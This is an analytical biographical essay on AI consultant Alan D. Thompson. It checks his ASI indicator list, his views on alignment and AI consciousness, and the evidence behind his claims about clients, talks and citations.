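Thompson defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a machine at expert human level in practically any field. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists 50 signs of its arrival and marks each as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved. The first few concern self-improving hardware and code, new mathematics and new inventions. Later ones include an AI-run company worth a billion dollars, the end of crime, a billion humanoid robots in homes and faster-than-light travel.

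Many of these go well beyond the definition. Faster-than-light travel, for example, is beyond human experts, and physics may not allow it. Others, such as a ban on human drivers, depend on politics at least as much as on intelligence. Item 42 is a brain implant that gives people the equivalent of an IQ above 1,000, the figure from his 2020 Mensa article.

In January 2026 the score was 0 out of 50, and he did not expect it to change until after AGI. Four months later, with the countdown at 97 percent, he marked the first two items, a major new mathematical proof and the resolution of a major conjecture, as achieved. An OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result justified marking both items, and it also showed that AI could reach expert level in one field while still handling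 simple tools poorly. Thompson then stopped tracking mathematics on the page.

Thompson gives partial marks more readily. In November 2025, when the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, he marked 20 items as partially achieved, including terraforming another planet. He explained that the marks meant there was organised work towards a goal, not that the goal was close. Even by that standard, the executive order that launched the program is very slight progress towards terraforming.

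He corrects some mistakes openly. In November 2026 he added an entry about AI agents that had found an apparently unrecorded Maya site in Mexico. When it turned out that researchers had mapped the site in 2025, he marked the entry as withdrawn and explained why.

### Optimism and alignment

Thompson is strongly optimistic about where AI is heading. In *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* (2024), he calls the present "the most exciting time in the history of humanity" and places it in the early stages of the singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes too fast to predict. He thinks people can do little to prepare except wait. His advice to himself, which he says is not meant for anyone else, is to live in a region with a lot of technology and not to buy property, because he expects AGI to make paying off a house look absurd "very soon". The advice about property is doubtful,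 since AGI might make building much cheaper but would not create more land near the centre of Sydney.

Thompson is optimistic about AI, but not about the way companies try to make it safe. Alignment means steering AI systems towards the goals people intend. In *AI Alignment*, Thompson (2023) calls it a "super wicked problem", a term for problems with a deadline, no central authority, and would-be solvers who are also causing them. He is especially critical of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. He calls this "a fool's errand", though he also compares it to democracy, as the worst method except for all the others so far.

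Most of his evidence concerns quality. He notes that GPT-4's score on a microeconomics exam fell by 14.7 percent after this training, and complains that ChatGPT refuses too much and rhymes too often. That exam is an unusually bad case, since GPT-4's average across all the exams in OpenAI's report was 73.7 percent before the training and 74.0 percent after it. He also cites a Meta study in which a model without this kind of training tied with or beat GPT-4 in 43 percent of comparisons. But GPT-4 won the other 57 percent, and Meta's model had learned from 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which is also a form of human guidance.

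His better argument is that "no human is smart enough to guide superintelligence". If a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, they will give high ratings to whatever looks right to them. Many alignment researchers share this worry. Thompson mentions one alternative, having an AI do the rating, which Anthropic tried in 2022. This reduces people's workload, but they still have to choose the AI's principles and need some way to tell whether it is really applying them.

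### AI consciousness

In March 2024, Thompson argued in *The Declaration on AI Consciousness & the Bill of Rights for AI* that models with trillions or quadrillions of parameters "may have affective states", or feelings. The bill of rights covers transparency, ethics and the recognition of those feelings.

Thompson explains in a note that he produced the declaration by giving Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness and asking it to rewrite the text for AI. In the original, a group of neuroscientists concluded from evidence about brains and behaviour that many animals, including all mammals and birds, have the brain structures that produce consciousness. A language model has no such structures, so that evidence does not support a version rewritten for AI, even if the argument keeps the same form. It also matters little that Claude wrote the new version, since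 Thompson had asked it to.

Thompson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2023 that he would be worried if it turned out that Claude's experience mattered as much as a dog's or a monkey's. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a model feels anything, because a model could be enormous and feel nothing. Thompson also added the declaration to his AGI countdown, between entries on a talking robot and a geometry program, and left the countdown at 72 percent.

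## Whom does he advise and address, and how far can his influence be checked?

Thompson is an independent AI consultant. On *Media*, a page for journalists and conference organisers, he says that his company is Life Architect and that he is based in Australia, with clients around the world. Elsewhere he describes himself as a researcher with no institutional affiliation. He still seemed to be working independently in late 2026. He was advertising talks on "2026–2027" AI in September and updating his AGI countdown in November.

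*AI consulting* lists his 2026 prices as US$5,500 for a 45-minute call and at least US$110,000 for a project, all paid in advance. He offers board briefings, AI strategy, plain explanations of the technology and help with fitting AI tools into a company's work. The prices don't show how many clients pay them.

### Talks

Thompson's *Speaking* page lists more than 50 talks, about two thirds of them in Australia. The hosts include Disney and AT&T in New York, but Australian companies and trade bodies are much more common. He has addressed mortgage brokers, bookkeepers, rural doctors, insurers, and a conference for plumbers and electricians.

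Most of the entries are undated, but Thompson gives years for the main ones in his CV. Some are also supported by a video or by testimonials on *Dr Alan D. Thompson*, his page at the speakers' bureau ICMI.

| Year | Host | Subject and audience, by his account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Australian Computer Society | Writing prompts for GPT-3 and later models; 700 people registered, online | None |
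| 2022 | Devoxx Belgium, a conference for software developers | Opening keynote on the state of AI; 4,000 delegates | Video; attendees' comments |
| 2023 | Bond University, Queensland | Language models and law | Testimonial |
| 2024 | Ernst & Young (EY) | "Smarter than we think"; 700 delegates in six countries | Testimonials |
| 2025 | International Symposium on Controversies in Psychiatry, Barcelona | GPT-5 and brain-machine interfaces | None |

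The testimonials are weaker evidence than a conference program, since ICMI chose them and earns money from bookings. Still, EY and Bond would probably object to invented ones. The date of the Bond talk is less certain. *Speaking* seems to run from newest to oldest and has Bond before Devoxx Belgium, which would put the talk in 2022 at the latest.

Hosts' own pages confirm some of the smaller engagements. The Real Estate Institute of Australia lists him as a featured speaker in *Dr Alan D. Thompson*. The Northern Territory Government lists his talk "Artificial Intelligence and your Business" in *Dr Alan D Thompson*, a page for October Business Month, a yearly program of events for local businesses. *Speaking* lists the talk only as "Northern Territory Government, AI Keynote", which sounds more like a briefing for officials.

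A few other entries are also imprecise. Thompson describes USAA, an American financial company, as having "37,000 delegates", but that is roughly its whole workforce and unlikely to have been his audience. He lists a keynote in Kentucky for the 2021 World Gifted Conference, which took place online.

### Teaching and television

Thompson says the Icelandic Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI) invited him in 2023 to design its first executive master's program in AI. He also lists a keynote for the program in Reykjavík. He does not say how much of his design ICAI used, or whether he taught anything beyond the keynote. His CV entry mentions GPT-4's special training in Icelandic, which OpenAI did with Iceland's government, but he does not claim a part in it. He says the Australian Institute of Management also invited him in 2023 to design an AI stream for its MBA.

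Thompson lists himself as "series consultant and expert" on *AI vs human: The creativity experiment*, a 2023 ABC program, but doesn't explain what he advised the producers on. His part in the ABC's earlier series on child prodigies is much clearer, because a newspaper reported that he had helped find two of the children.

### Clients he names and clients he doesn't

Thompson names only a few of the organisations he has advised. His CV lists the engineering firm Mott MacDonald and the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson. ICMI adds PwC, the mining company Glencore and the family office of the inventor James Dyson. The others are anonymous and include a "private sovereign wealth fund" with more than $1 trillion and "Major UN, EU, G7 governments". He also mentions a confidential invitation to train congressional departments and federal agencies. He says many of his clients have non-disclosure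 agreements with him, some of which forbid him to identify them.

Consultants often work under such agreements, so the missing names are no reason to doubt that the clients exist. But outsiders can't find out who they were, what he told them or whether they acted on it. The descriptions don't help much either. Sovereign wealth funds belong to states, so a "private" one is a contradiction, unless he means that the fund is secretive. An invitation to train officials does not show that he trained them. We may not learn much even from a named client. The Johnson & Johnson testimonial is praise for his "awesomely infectious presentation style", which sounds like a response to a talk.

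His biographies also say that he advises member states of the European Union, the Commonwealth and the World Trade Organization. *Speaking* lists a keynote and a video for the government of Malta. Malta belongs to all three organizations, so work for that one country could account for the whole list.

The biggest claim is about the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies. ICMI says Thompson is "advising most Fortune 500s", and the biography on OBM contains nearly the same claim. "Most" would mean at least 251 companies, which would take almost five years to reach at one new client a week.

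The claim probably started with Thompson's newsletter, The Memo. In his CV, he writes only that it has readers from the majority of Fortune 500 companies. The speaker biographies seem to present these readers as clients, but an employee can subscribe to a newsletter without the company hiring its author as an adviser.

Even the claim about readers is hard to confirm. On The Memo's subscription page, Thompson names about 165 organisations that had paid subscribers in February 2026, many of them universities or foreign companies, and then adds "a few thousand more". If The Memo has fewer than 1,000 paid subscribers, as its Substack badge suggests, they can't come from thousands of organisations.

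### Citations by governments and companies

An author note now on Thompson's page about Nvidia's Megatron language models (Thompson, 2021) describes him as "advising everyone from Apple to the US Government" and his analysis as having "shaped how governments and Fortune 500s approach artificial intelligence". He may have private clients at both Apple and the US government, but the public evidence he offers is mostly a list of documents that cite him, which are much easier to check than the advisory work.

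His best-known "US Gov" citation is a working paper by one economist. Korinek (2023), in *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, described 25 ways for economists to use models such as ChatGPT. He cited Thompson's illustrated overview of ChatGPT twice, both times in the introduction:

- For an estimate that ChatGPT produced as much text every 14 days as all the printed works of humanity.
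- For a report that ChatGPT had scored 147 on a verbal IQ test, which Korinek used to warn readers against underestimating language models.

The first estimate looks far too high. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010. If those books averaged 50,000 words, the 100 million people who had tried ChatGPT would each have had to generate about 65,000 words, the length of a short novel, in a fortnight to match them. The IQ score has the same problems as Thompson's earlier IQ claims. But little in the paper depends on either figure, because Korinek judged the 25 uses by trying them himself. He later published a version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, a leading journal.

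Korinek also introduced Thompson as "a former Chairman for Mensa International", but Thompson had chaired a committee of the organization, not the organization itself. The mistake is understandable, because Thompson wrote in the author note to his 2022 paper on training data that he had held positions "as chairman for Mensa International" and did not mention the committee.

Thompson's table of citations labels three entries "US Gov", but only one of them, the Department of Energy, is part of the government. The other two are the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issued Korinek's working paper, and the think tank Brookings, both private non-profit organisations. The OBM biography also describes Korinek's paper as "the US Government's economic research report on AI".

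The G7 citation is closer to policymaking. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked eight outside experts to report on AI. They received the report on 19 December 2024, according to Scorca (2024) in *Rapporto "Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policy Making"*. In a passage on who controls training data, Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, cite Thompson's GPT-5 paper for the estimate that future models may use synthetic data, meaning data that AI produces, for up to 70 percent of their training. They add that this shift may eventually make real-world data less important.

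So a figure from a largely speculative paper did reach the finance ministers of seven governments, but this is real influence of a very limited kind. Thompson's paper is one of 113 references, and a few pages before citing it, the panel warned that synthetic data has "significant limitations". The panel's ten recommendations, on matters such as cybersecurity, staff expertise and the labour market, are non-binding and would be the same without him. The panel also noted that its members might not endorse every point, so Thompson's label for the citation, "G7 governments (7 member states)", suggests much more support than he had.

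Korinek was one of the eight experts. He may well have brought Thompson's work to the panel, in which case the "US Gov" and G7 citations would both come from the same reader. Videgaray and colleagues do not say who wrote which passage.

The researchers at Apple and Microsoft cited an edition of Thompson's The Memo for the estimated sizes of other companies' large models. In *UI-JEPA*, Fu, Anantha and colleagues (2024) compared those models with a small one they had built, which infers what someone is trying to do from a recording of them using a phone. Their tables list GPT-4 Turbo at 880 billion parameters and their own model at 4.4 billion. The estimates help show how small their model is, but have no bearing on how accurately it identified what people wanted.

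*MEDEC*, a 2024 paper by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues at Microsoft, tested whether language models could find and correct mistakes in 3,848 medical texts. The researchers needed rough sizes for models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, and their footnote lists Thompson's page on o1 with four other web pages. They gave the estimates only as context and wrote that they "cannot vouch for their accuracy". They used the sizes to group models in a table of results, but the scores don't depend on them.

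This caution matters because Ben Abacha and colleagues collected the sizes from public websites, but readers could easily take them for inside information, since the paper came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. An estimate can look better established each time someone reputable repeats it, even if nobody has learned more about the model.

Eight of the 11 academic entries in Thompson's list of citations involve the Models Table, and several of the 11 are for courses. A more doubtful industry entry is for Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training AI and used his chart about training data in a 2022 guide. Thompson adds "as used by OpenAI" to the company's name. OpenAI has used the company's software, but that does not mean it used the guide or the chart.

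### The Oxford Union and Joe Rogan

In his CV, Thompson lists "Oxford Union debate on AI ethics, using Megatron-11B" under work for academia. The debate took place in December 2021 at the end of a postgraduate course at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Alex Connock and Andrew Stephen, who ran the course, had a language model write speeches for and against the motion that AI would never be ethical. Their article about the event, *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (The Next Web, 2021), does not mention Thompson, and neither does the school's *Powerful artificial intelligence debates its own existence*.

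Connock and Stephen probably did use his Megatron page, however, which dates from September 2021. There, Thompson attributes Megatron to Nvidia's "Applied Deep Learning Research team" and says it was based on work by Google. Connock and Stephen describe it in almost the same way and give the same figures for the training data, including 63 million news articles and 38 gigabytes of text connected with Reddit.

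An apparent mistake supports the same conclusion. According to Thompson's timeline, those figures belong to Megatron-11B, which Facebook trained using Nvidia's method. Saïd Business School names the 11B model but credits Nvidia with developing it. Someone who took the description from the top of Thompson's page and the data from further down could easily have mixed up the two companies. This is not proof, because the organisers could also have found the figures in the original papers.

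Either way, there is no sign that Thompson spoke at the debate or helped to organise it. In his 2022 author note he claimed only "citations in" the debate, which is more accurate than the CV entry.

Thompson's biography also mentions that he was called a "hyper-optimist" on the popular podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The description suits him. He links to a video but does not name the speaker, who could have been Rogan or a guest.
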